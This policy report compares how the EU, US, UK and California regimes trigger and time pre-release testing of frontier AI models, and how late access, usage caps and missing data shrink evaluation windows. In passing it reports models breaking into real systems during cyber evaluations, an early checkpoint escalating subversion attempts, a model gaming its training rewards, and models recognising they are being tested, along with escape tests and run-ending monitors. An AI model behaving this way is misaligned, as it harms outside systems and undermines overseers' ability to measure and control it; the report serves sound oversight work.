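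These standards apply to outside evaluators as well as the developer's own staff. A signatory must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless its model is similarly safe or its early search for them fails. The Code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the evaluators then need another 20 business days, the developer has to start looking at least eight weeks before release. The exception for a failed search is a weak point because a developer could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then go ahead alone. It would have to justify the lack of outside evaluators in its report to the AI Office and account for the added uncertainty when judging the risk.

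### Who decides in Europe, and what a refusal costs

Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, which is an unusually broad condition. It has to leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests failed to draw out its full capabilities, or safeguards fail. But the signatory writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk itself, and it does not need the AI Office's approval before a release.

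The AI Office may not receive the full evaluation results until three weeks after a model's public release. A signatory normally has to provide its report by the day of release, but it can take up to 15 business days longer if the Office believes it is acting in good faith. In that case, the signatory first sends an interim report justifying its decision to release the model. The delay is reasonable for a minor update, but for a model near a dangerous capability threshold it defeats much of the purpose of early reporting. The Office could prevent this by refusing the extension.

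Another gap concerns models that a company keeps for internal use. Release triggers a full assessment under the Code, but the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never meant to be released. At most, the Code would have required light tests at points the developer had chosen. The Code also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI took a week to discover the breach, and the five days would have started only then.

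A company can refuse to sign the Code without penalty, but it can't opt out of the Act. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. On paper, these powers make the European regime the strongest of those described here. But they apply mainly after release, when the model may already have done harm.

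### Executive Order 14409

In the United States, the federal government has relied on Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the order to the arrival of models such as Claude Mythos that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

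The order gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark for cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, decides in consultation with other officials which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for the developers of those models. It would work as follows:

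1. A developer asks the government whether a model, which may still be in development, is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners, who use the early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The trigger covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

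Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't train on its questions, so the government avoids the doubt about leaked answers that led OpenAI to build a new test for Astra. Keeping the threshold secret also avoids giving attackers a list of the abilities that the government fears most. However, a developer can't work out from its own tests when the 30 days are due, so it has to approach the government early enough to find out. Outsiders also can't check whether a model that should have qualified went through the process.

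In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be weeks before public release. News reports often describe them as a period before public release instead. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, government access could begin as early as 1 September and would end before October. The government would have its findings in time to influence both releases.

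However, the order provides for at most 30 days of access, so a developer that offered three days would still be within its terms. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the American maximum is roughly equal to the period that the EU's Code treats as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

An earlier draft provided for 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump declined to sign that draft in May, and that an early version would have made the process mandatory. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, it rises by about 25% in 30 days and nearly doubles in 90, so a model held for three months could lose much of its lead before reaching its first customers. A 30-day window would seriously hinder laboratory trials in biology, but it is less of a problem for an order that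 covers only cyber ability, since evaluators can run most cyber tests in days or weeks.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the point and contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach".

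### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time or nearly on time. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

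The White House has not made its framework for testing AI models public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would learn the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that this had not changed by 10 September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

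Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark questions and perhaps for the score that counts as dangerous, but it is much harder to defend for the procedure. The government could, without helping any attacker, publish how long a review takes, who decides and what happens if the result is late. Developers that weren't at the August meeting need this information most, because they may be training a model that qualifies and not know what the government will expect of them.

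The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism, that no outsider can catch a mistake because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu proposes that research centres with long-standing defence contracts act as independent assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. She also wants published criteria for trusted partners. The idea is practical because the centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. Liu concedes that another assessor would take time, which would use up some of the 30 days. The centres could limit the delay by checking the benchmark in advance instead of reviewing each model.

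### Whether it amounts to licensing

Critics on both the left and the right describe the system as licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a group friendly to the technology industry, had already argued in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order was setting up an involuntary approval regime.

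Two events in June support them. The government put export controls on Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Forlini says this effectively took them off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that the process should not become "the long-term default". GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

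Both events came before the August framework existed, so they don't show how it works in practice. With Anthropic's models, the government used export controls, a legal power it had before the order and would keep if it withdrew the framework. What happened in June showed that a company considering whether to refuse a voluntary review has to take that power into account. Mondaq concludes, more cautiously, that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

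The order's defenders can fairly reply that it does not impose licensing, because American developers do not need permission before they act. A court could not punish a company for ignoring the framework. The government may also have had good reason to step in, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were among the most capable models of their time and a two-week delay is minor compared with the harm a serious flaw might cause.

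In one respect, though, the American arrangement is worse for developers than a licence, because a licensing law would normally state the criteria, set a deadline for the decision and allow an appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies can now lose a flagship product with little notice, under criteria the public has never seen. It argues that only legislation by Congress would also bind the next administration. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners against companies they are in conflict with. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company had sued.

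The system is a strong check on releases when the government chooses to use it, but outsiders can't predict when that will be. Developers can't plan a release around it as they could around a fixed 30-day review, because the government may intervene after launch.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, works under agreements with individual companies. It had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic by May 2026, when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the new agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments after deployment and other research. Experts from other agencies can join through a task force on AI and national security.

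The agreements let CAISI test for more risks than the executive order does, because they cover national security risks, which include biological weapons as well as hacking. They are also weaker, because CAISI tests a model only if the developer offers it, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the result before launching. OpenAI's policy blueprint would make the tests compulsory for the most capable models, but the results still would not be binding.

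CAISI's right to test models after deployment deserves more attention because it lets the government measure gains from new tools and better elicitation without waiting for the next launch. CAISI would still need a trigger for these tests, such as a maximum interval between tests or a published attack method that works on a model it has already assessed.

### The Accord's deadlines

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, usually called the Accord, on internal controls and outside auditors. On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies and set dates for carrying it out (CNA, 2026).

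| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment and stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

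All of these duties fall due on calendar dates, regardless of when a company releases a model. A company could release its most capable model on 15 January, after hiring the auditor but before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Another company that released nothing until March would have to meet the same dates.

Fixed dates suit a duty like hiring an auditor better than they suit a capability test, because hiring takes about the same effort at any stage of a training run and anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor. The dates also put some pressure on companies to finish the work, unlike a promise to act "when appropriate". But they only cover appointing people and setting rules. Someone still has to decide when the auditor examines a model and whether the company has to wait for the findings. Otherwise, the Accord could produce well-staffed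 teams that examine each model after its launch.

The wording on the board committee is also softer than the rest, since the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. The Accord sets no legal penalty for missing any of the dates, so a company that falls behind risks embarrassing itself and displeasing an administration that has shown it can restrict a model.

### How the United Kingdom's institute chooses models

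Britain's AISI can't test every model, and no law requires developers to submit their models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that it selects models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). AISI usually tests these models before release, under voluntary agreements.

This criterion compares a new model with the industry's best so far, whereas most company policies compare it with the developer's own previous model. Suppose the leading company's model completes a cyberattack in 60% of attempts, and a second company's new model reaches 55%, up from 10% for its predecessor. That is a large jump for the second company, but it adds little to what AISI already knows about the frontier.

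Concentrating on the frontier is a sensible use of limited staff, because AISI's main task is to tell the government what AI can now do. This focus is less suited to protecting the public from a particular product, since a slightly less capable model could be more dangerous than the frontier model if its developer has much weaker safeguards. AISI also has to guess which models represent a jump in capability before testing them, presumably from the developer's own early results.

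### The access dispute of September 2026

In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

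By then AISI had already missed one important model, Claude Mythos 5.1. De Zoete wrote that AISI had no access to it because Anthropic had made it available only to a set of organisations in the United States. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, though. The request may explain the difference, but Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test the new models. That is a stronger claim than Politico's, since a request for American tests to come first delays British access but doesn't rule it out.

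Delays can add up when both governments want results before a launch. If the American review takes the full 30 days and AISI then needs three weeks, a developer that waits for both delays its launch by more than seven weeks, compared with 30 days if the two institutes test at the same time. A company under pressure to launch would probably not wait for the second review, and AISI would then be testing a model that the public already had.

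The case for letting the US government test a model before other governments do is strongest when the model can find flaws in widely used software. Each additional group with access makes a leak or theft more likely, and the US government would want to repair its own systems before that happens. But British systems run much of the same software, so Britain has a similar reason to want early access. AISI has also produced some of the best public evidence on the cyber abilities of these models, including its tests of Mythos Preview, so excluding it would deprive the United States of useful information.

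The dispute eased in October. The White House reversed its position after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph story cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October, Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all of them.

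That leaves some doubt about how complete the reversal was. The American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the one model Narayan named comes from Google. His statement is good evidence that AISI was back at work on frontier models, but it doesn't establish that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He also acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Testers already depended on developers for access, and now a foreign government can also hold up a test that the developer is willing to allow.

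### Duties under state law

American states have mostly required developers to report on their testing rather than to run particular tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main example. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role that outside evaluators played. No official has to find the results acceptable, so the developer can lawfully deploy the model even if the report describes thin evidence.

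Other duties recur on a schedule. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This reporting duty applies to models before their release, which few other rules do. But it covers only the assessments a developer has made, so a developer that does little testing will not have much to report.

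SB 53 also makes a company's own promises enforceable. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its published framework. If Anthropic still promised a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, missing one could now lead to a financial penalty as well as damage its credibility. This gives companies more reason to keep such promises, but also a reason to write them vaguely.

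New York came closer to setting a legal condition for release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours from discovering a safety incident to report it, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

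### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers a test | What has to wait | How long testing may take | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Trigger points the developer chooses, for light tests; release, material changes or six months, for full assessments | Development, release and use, until the developer finds the risks acceptable | At least 20 business days for most evaluations, as guidance | No penalty for not signing the Code; fines and possible withdrawal for breaking the Act |
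| US executive order | A score above a classified cyber threshold, if the developer takes part | Release to trusted partners, by agreement | Up to 30 days | No penalty under the order, but the government has restricted models by other means |
| CAISI's agreements | The developer offers a model | Nothing | Set between CAISI and the developer | No legal penalty |
| The Accord | None; auditors and controls are due on fixed dates | Nothing | No testing period; deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No legal penalty |
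| UK's AISI | An industry-wide jump in capability, if the developer gives access | Nothing | A few days to several weeks | No legal penalty; AISI goes without the test |
| California's SB 53 | None directly; a release makes a report due | Release, until the developer publishes the report | No testing period | Up to $1 million per violation for a missing report or a broken framework |

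## Late access, missing data and short evaluation windows

The evaluation window is the time between an evaluator's first working access and the date when results are due, so it shrinks when access comes late and the deadline stays the same. The EU's Code treats 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, but an evaluator who can't log in until day 13 has much less time than that.

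### Five causes of delay

The right response to a delay depends on its cause, because the cause determines who could have prevented it.

| Cause | Example | Who can shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not ready | Post-training takes two weeks longer than planned | The developer, but only in part |
| Nobody has granted access | Employees use the model while lawyers negotiate the evaluator's contract | The developer, or a government that has asked it to wait |
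| The access is too limited to use | The evaluator gets only a version that refuses most requests, or a low usage cap | The developer |
| Information or test data is missing | Nobody has measured how well people do on the same tasks | The developer for training data, the evaluator for its own tests |
| The study is slow | A laboratory trial lasts eight weeks | The evaluator, by starting before the model exists |

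A developer that is slow to grant access may blame the delay on an unfinished model. Outsiders can test that excuse by asking whether employees already use the model. Anthropic deployed several early snapshots internally throughout the later stages of training, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. AISI received its snapshot on 22 September 2025. A version good enough to test therefore probably existed earlier, and AISI could have started with it.

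### How long evaluators have had

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less before its release, and to Claude Sonnet 4 for a week. They found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days of access.

The time was shorter still for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic published a summary in which AISI reported testing an early snapshot over three working days. AISI may have had access for longer, but three days is the only figure in the summary.

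Reports of short testing windows date back to at least 2024, when US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described the institutes' access as lasting for "a limited period". In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had once taken months. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they sometimes had days where they used to have weeks. Anonymous accounts can't show how common this is, but they are consistent with the published figures.

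Three days is much less than the one to two weeks AISI estimates for even its lightest automated tests, including quality checks and a report. To cope with short windows, its staff design the tests, decide how to score them and draft the report, leaving gaps for the results, before they receive a model. They can't prepare the final prompts and tools in advance, because those depend on how the new model behaves.

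According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can find obvious problems with basic prompting and public benchmarks. They usually can't design new tests, build special software for the model or repeat tests that failed. These steps are the most likely to reveal an ability that a quick test has missed.

Frequent releases make longer evaluation windows harder to arrange. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on that model's release, argues that a few days is not enough for outside testers and notes that even Anthropic now releases models only a month or two apart. A window of 20 business days takes about four weeks, most or all of a one-month gap. Small evaluation teams can't give every release that much time, so it makes sense to reserve the full window for models that are materially more capable and run quick comparisons on minor updates.

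### How a usage cap uses up the window

Access can start on time and still be too slow. Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks, plans eight attempts at each, and allows 2 million tokens per attempt. The tests need 3.2 billion tokens, which would take 64 hours of continuous running at 50 million tokens an hour.

If four testers share that capacity equally, each gets 12.5 million tokens an hour, and the same plan takes 256 hours, or nearly 11 days. The cap has the same effect as giving the evaluator access eight days late, though the developer can truthfully report that it granted access on time.

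An evaluator with only three days would have to cut the plan, because its share of the capacity comes to 900 million tokens, 28% of what it needs. Each way of cutting has a different effect on the result:

- Fewer tokens per attempt can turn successes into failures, since some models keep improving until the budget runs out.
- Fewer attempts can hide rare successes. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but only a 19% chance in two.
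- Fewer tasks, chosen at random, make the score less precise without pushing it down.

The evaluator should therefore cut the number of tasks first. A random sample of 50 tasks, with all eight attempts and the full token budget, takes 64 hours at the shared rate and fits within three days, though the standard error of the overall score roughly doubles. If a few tasks represent the gravest danger, the evaluator should run all of those and sample from the rest.

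This plan leaves only eight hours to spare. If the evaluator discovers on the second day that its software has been cutting off long attempts, it won't have time to start again. An access agreement should therefore state how many tokens an hour each evaluator will get, as well as the date access begins.

### When data is missing

Evaluators may have the model and enough capacity but lack the data they need to interpret a score. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than minimal information about training data, such as which topics it had excluded.

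An evaluator who doesn't know what was in the training data may miss leaked answers and may also misread a low score. If a developer removed virology papers from the training data, the model may do badly on virology questions. Removing the papers protects the public reasonably well while the developer hosts the model, but much less if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model on the missing papers.

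Evaluators can guard against leaked answers by using held-out tasks, which they have never published. Held-out cybersecurity tasks are expensive. EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, received a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million, and a task loses its value once the flaw becomes public.

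One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but it would mean letting a model with unknown cyber abilities attack real systems to measure those abilities.

If held-out tasks aren't ready, public tasks can still provide useful evidence. Leaked answers push scores up, so a low score is informative if the elicitation was good. A high score could reflect either leaked answers or real capability, and the developer should treat it as a possible warning until the evaluator has new tasks. AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, since a developer that keeps the prompts could later train on them, even by accident.

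Evaluators also often lack a human baseline, a measurement of how well people do on the same tasks. To produce one, AISI has to decide how expert the participants should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and how to motivate them. Without a baseline, an evaluator can conclude that a new model is better than its predecessor, but not that it matches an expert. This is a serious problem if the capability threshold refers to human performance. However, evaluators can collect a baseline months before the model exists, so they should rarely need to delay a release to obtain one.

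Some tests are harder to prepare because they depend on classified knowledge or on biological details that could help someone build a weapon. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security. Other evaluators can use a safe substitute, such as a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, but AISI warns that experts need to check whether success with the substitute indicates the dangerous ability.

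### A biology trial that outlasted its models

Some studies take so long that the models change before the results appear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, the largest public study of whether AI helps novices with such work. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off.

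The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They received goals and materials, but no protocols or technical help. The main outcome was whether they could complete three tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

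Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference is not statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but this narrowly missed significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

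The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. At the completion rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With a better estimate of the baseline, they would have seen the problem in advance. They suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials, but either would slow the next study.

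The results also cover a changing set of models, because participants got GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it rose almost sixfold in that time. Anthropic's old fourfold rule would have required a new test before the first test's results were published.

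If Hong and colleagues had found that mid-2025 models clearly helped novices, the result would have remained useful, since later and stronger models would probably help at least as much. Their finding of no significant effect can't be applied to later models in the same way, and they caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk at the frontier.

These limits support the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion to run such trials periodically rather than for each release. The trials can then serve as a check on quicker tests. AISI uses human studies to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then tracks that level with automated tests. The trial shows why the check is necessary. Its models were chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, yet most novices who used them still failed.

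### Anthropic's halt of outside cyber tests

A developer may also have a good safety reason to withhold access. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their full ability.

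Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly halted its own. The halt to outside evaluations lasted "several weeks", according to Reuters, and Anthropic announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed. The company did not say exactly when the halt began or whether any release had waited for the tests to resume.

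The halt was justified, because continuing could have harmed more outsiders. But Anthropic stopped its own tests only briefly, so for part of the halt its staff were probably the only people who could measure the cyber abilities of its unreleased models. If a release had been due then, evaluators with secure environments would have lost their testing window because of someone else's mistake.

Anthropic resumed the outside tests with safety practices that themselves take time. Evaluators should verify that the test environment is sealed, then ask the model to try to escape, ideally at length, under close human supervision. They should also confirm that every task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task may look for a way around it. Each prompt should state what the model may attack, and a monitor should be able to end a run that goes beyond those limits.

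Evaluators can check the tasks before they receive the model, and practise the escape test with an older model. But they have to repeat the escape test with the new model, which takes up part of the window. If the test takes two days, an evaluator with three days has one left for measuring the model's abilities, while an evaluator with 20 has 18. Better containment therefore strengthens the case for longer windows.

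### What to do when results will be late

The developer can postpone the step that depends on the results. After the incidents, Anthropic paused training for several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models attempt tasks during training. At the end of August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments still needed human review. OpenAI likewise held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Postponement is the only response that preserves all of the planned evidence, but it is usually the most expensive for the developer.

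Alternatively, evaluators can run a shorter test and report its limits. In three days with Claude Opus 4.6, AISI found no case of the model sabotaging safety research. It cautioned that the model might do so very rarely, or wait until it was confident of not being caught, and that the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios. The result reasonably supports the conclusion that the model was not prone to blatant sabotage in those scenarios. AISI was testing the model's behaviour rather than its dangerous capabilities, but the report of a short capability test needs to state its limits in the same way.

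Apollo Research instead declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It saw no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo declined because it judged that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time. Anthropic published a statement, which Apollo co-wrote, that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6."

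Apollo's refusal was more informative than a weak pass, because nobody could cite its work as reassurance. AISI's experience also suggests that the problem was complicated. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions in AISI's scenarios, but when asked to pick out the test from a pair of conversations, it was right 80% of the time. Apollo and AISI used different tests and perhaps different model snapshots, so each might have reached a different view with more time.

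However, declining to give a finding didn't stop Anthropic from releasing the model. Such a refusal can affect a release only if a gate specifies what happens when a result is missing.

Releasing a model to few users, as with Claude Mythos Preview, reduces the number of people who could misuse it while testing continues. But a small release is not always cautious. Partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was still developing safety practices for them at the end of August. A small release also provides little evidence about determined attackers.

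The least cautious response is to release the model first and publish or finish the evaluation later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, about three weeks later. Until the card appeared, outsiders couldn't judge whether the evidence had been good enough for the release, though Google may have finished the tests beforehand.

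Public use also provides evidence about a model's risks. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its confidence rested partly on the model already being public. Wide use makes common failures easier to find, so it is reasonable to update a judgement after release. But this doesn't justify releasing the next model early, because people would bear the risk before anyone had the evidence.

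### Testing a stand-in model

A stand-in model is an earlier checkpoint or a similar model that evaluators test in place of the one the developer will release. AISI considered doing most of its testing this way, because stand-ins are available sooner. It saw two open scientific questions: how similar the two models need to be, and how to measure that similarity.

Evaluators test the stand-in thoroughly, then check whether the final model differs in ways that matter. This second step is easy to neglect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic did the check itself and found no significant differences on the dimensions that it or the outside evaluators had studied. For Opus 4.6, AISI later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for both its main test snapshot and the final model. AISI's confirmation is better evidence because it didn't rely only on the developer's word.

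Testing an early checkpoint can also make the final model look worse than it is. Apollo found that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 escalated its attempts at subversion on its own initiative. Apollo advised against releasing that version, and Anthropic released a later one after further training. Apollo's warning was valid for the checkpoint but couldn't establish how the released model would behave.

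Other differences can be harder to notice. Anthropic found that the final Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than earlier training snapshots to point out that a scenario was a test, though outside evaluators may not have received those snapshots. If evaluators test a stand-in that is worse at recognising tests than the final model, they may measure its behaviour correctly but be wrong to expect the same from the final model.

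A developer may also abandon the version it has shared. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. An evaluator testing a checkpoint from those three days would have been testing a version Anthropic no longer planned to build on.

The final check has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose the stand-in solves 40% of 200 tasks, and the evaluator has time to run only 50 of them, chosen at random, on the final model. If the evaluator compares the two overall scores, the difference has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a real gain of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Comparing both models on the same 50 tasks is more precise, because the difficulty of the tasks then affects both scores equally. If the stand-in scored close to a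 capability threshold, though, the evaluator should run the full set on the final model.

### Starting the window at working access

Suppose a developer promises an outside evaluator 20 business days of access to a model before its release. The evaluator should get access on day 1 and deliver results by day 20, and the developer plans to release the model on day 21. But the evaluator doesn't get working access until day 13, 12 business days late.

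| | Window fixed to the release date | Window starts at working access |
|---|---|---|
| Working access | Day 13 | Day 13 |
| Results due | Day 20 | Day 32 |
| Release | Day 21 | Day 33 |
| Time for testing | 8 days | 20 days |
| Who bears the delay | The evaluator, and the people a missed danger might harm | The developer |

If the evaluation window ends on a fixed release date, the developer loses nothing by giving access late, and may even benefit because the evaluator has less time to find a problem. If the window instead starts when the evaluator has working access, each day of delay postpones the release by a day. At the illustrative $30 million a week used earlier for gates, the 12 days would cost the developer $72 million. A company facing that cost would probably sort out the contract and login details in advance.

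Whether the extra 12 days are worth $72 million depends on how far the developer can undo the release. That example assumed a 1% chance of danger and $50 billion of harm. If the evaluator would detect the danger 20% of the time in eight days and 50% of the time in 20, the longer window prevents an expected $150 million of harm when the release can't be undone, as when the developer publishes the weights. If the developer could withdraw the model before 5% of the harm had occurred, the longer window would prevent less than $7.5 million of expected harm.

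As with unclear results, the decision to delay a step can depend on whether the developer can undo it. A small, monitored release could begin on day 21 if other evidence supports it, while the public release and any publication of the weights wait until day 33.

The rule also needs to define working access. The evaluator should have the agreed version of the model, with safeguards on or off as agreed, and enough capacity to run its planned tests. The two sides can check this with a short trial agreed in advance, such as running ten sample tasks at the promised speed for an hour. The window starts when the trial succeeds. If the developer later withdraws access, as Anthropic did after the July incidents, the window pauses until access returns.

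The window should keep running when the evaluator causes a delay, for example because its staff aren't available on day 13 or its test software fails. Each side then bears the delays it could have prevented. This rule fits delays caused by a government less well, because neither side controls them, but moving the start of the window at least keeps them from reducing the evidence.

### The objections of a veto and a changing model

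Under this rule the release has to wait for the evaluators, but they don't have a veto, because the window has an end. On day 32 the evaluator delivers whatever it has, even if that is a partial result or a refusal to give a finding. It can't extend the window by asking for more time, and the agreed trial prevents it from claiming indefinitely that the access doesn't work.

The objection is stronger if a gate also requires the evaluator's approval. An evaluator that never approves anything could then block a release indefinitely, and a slow one could have nearly the same effect. The solution is to give the evaluator its 20 days but have the gate assign someone else to decide what a missing or unclear result means. For a step that the developer can't undo, that person may well decide to wait. The delay then results from missing evidence rather than the evaluator's preference, and the developer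 can ask another evaluator to supply that evidence.

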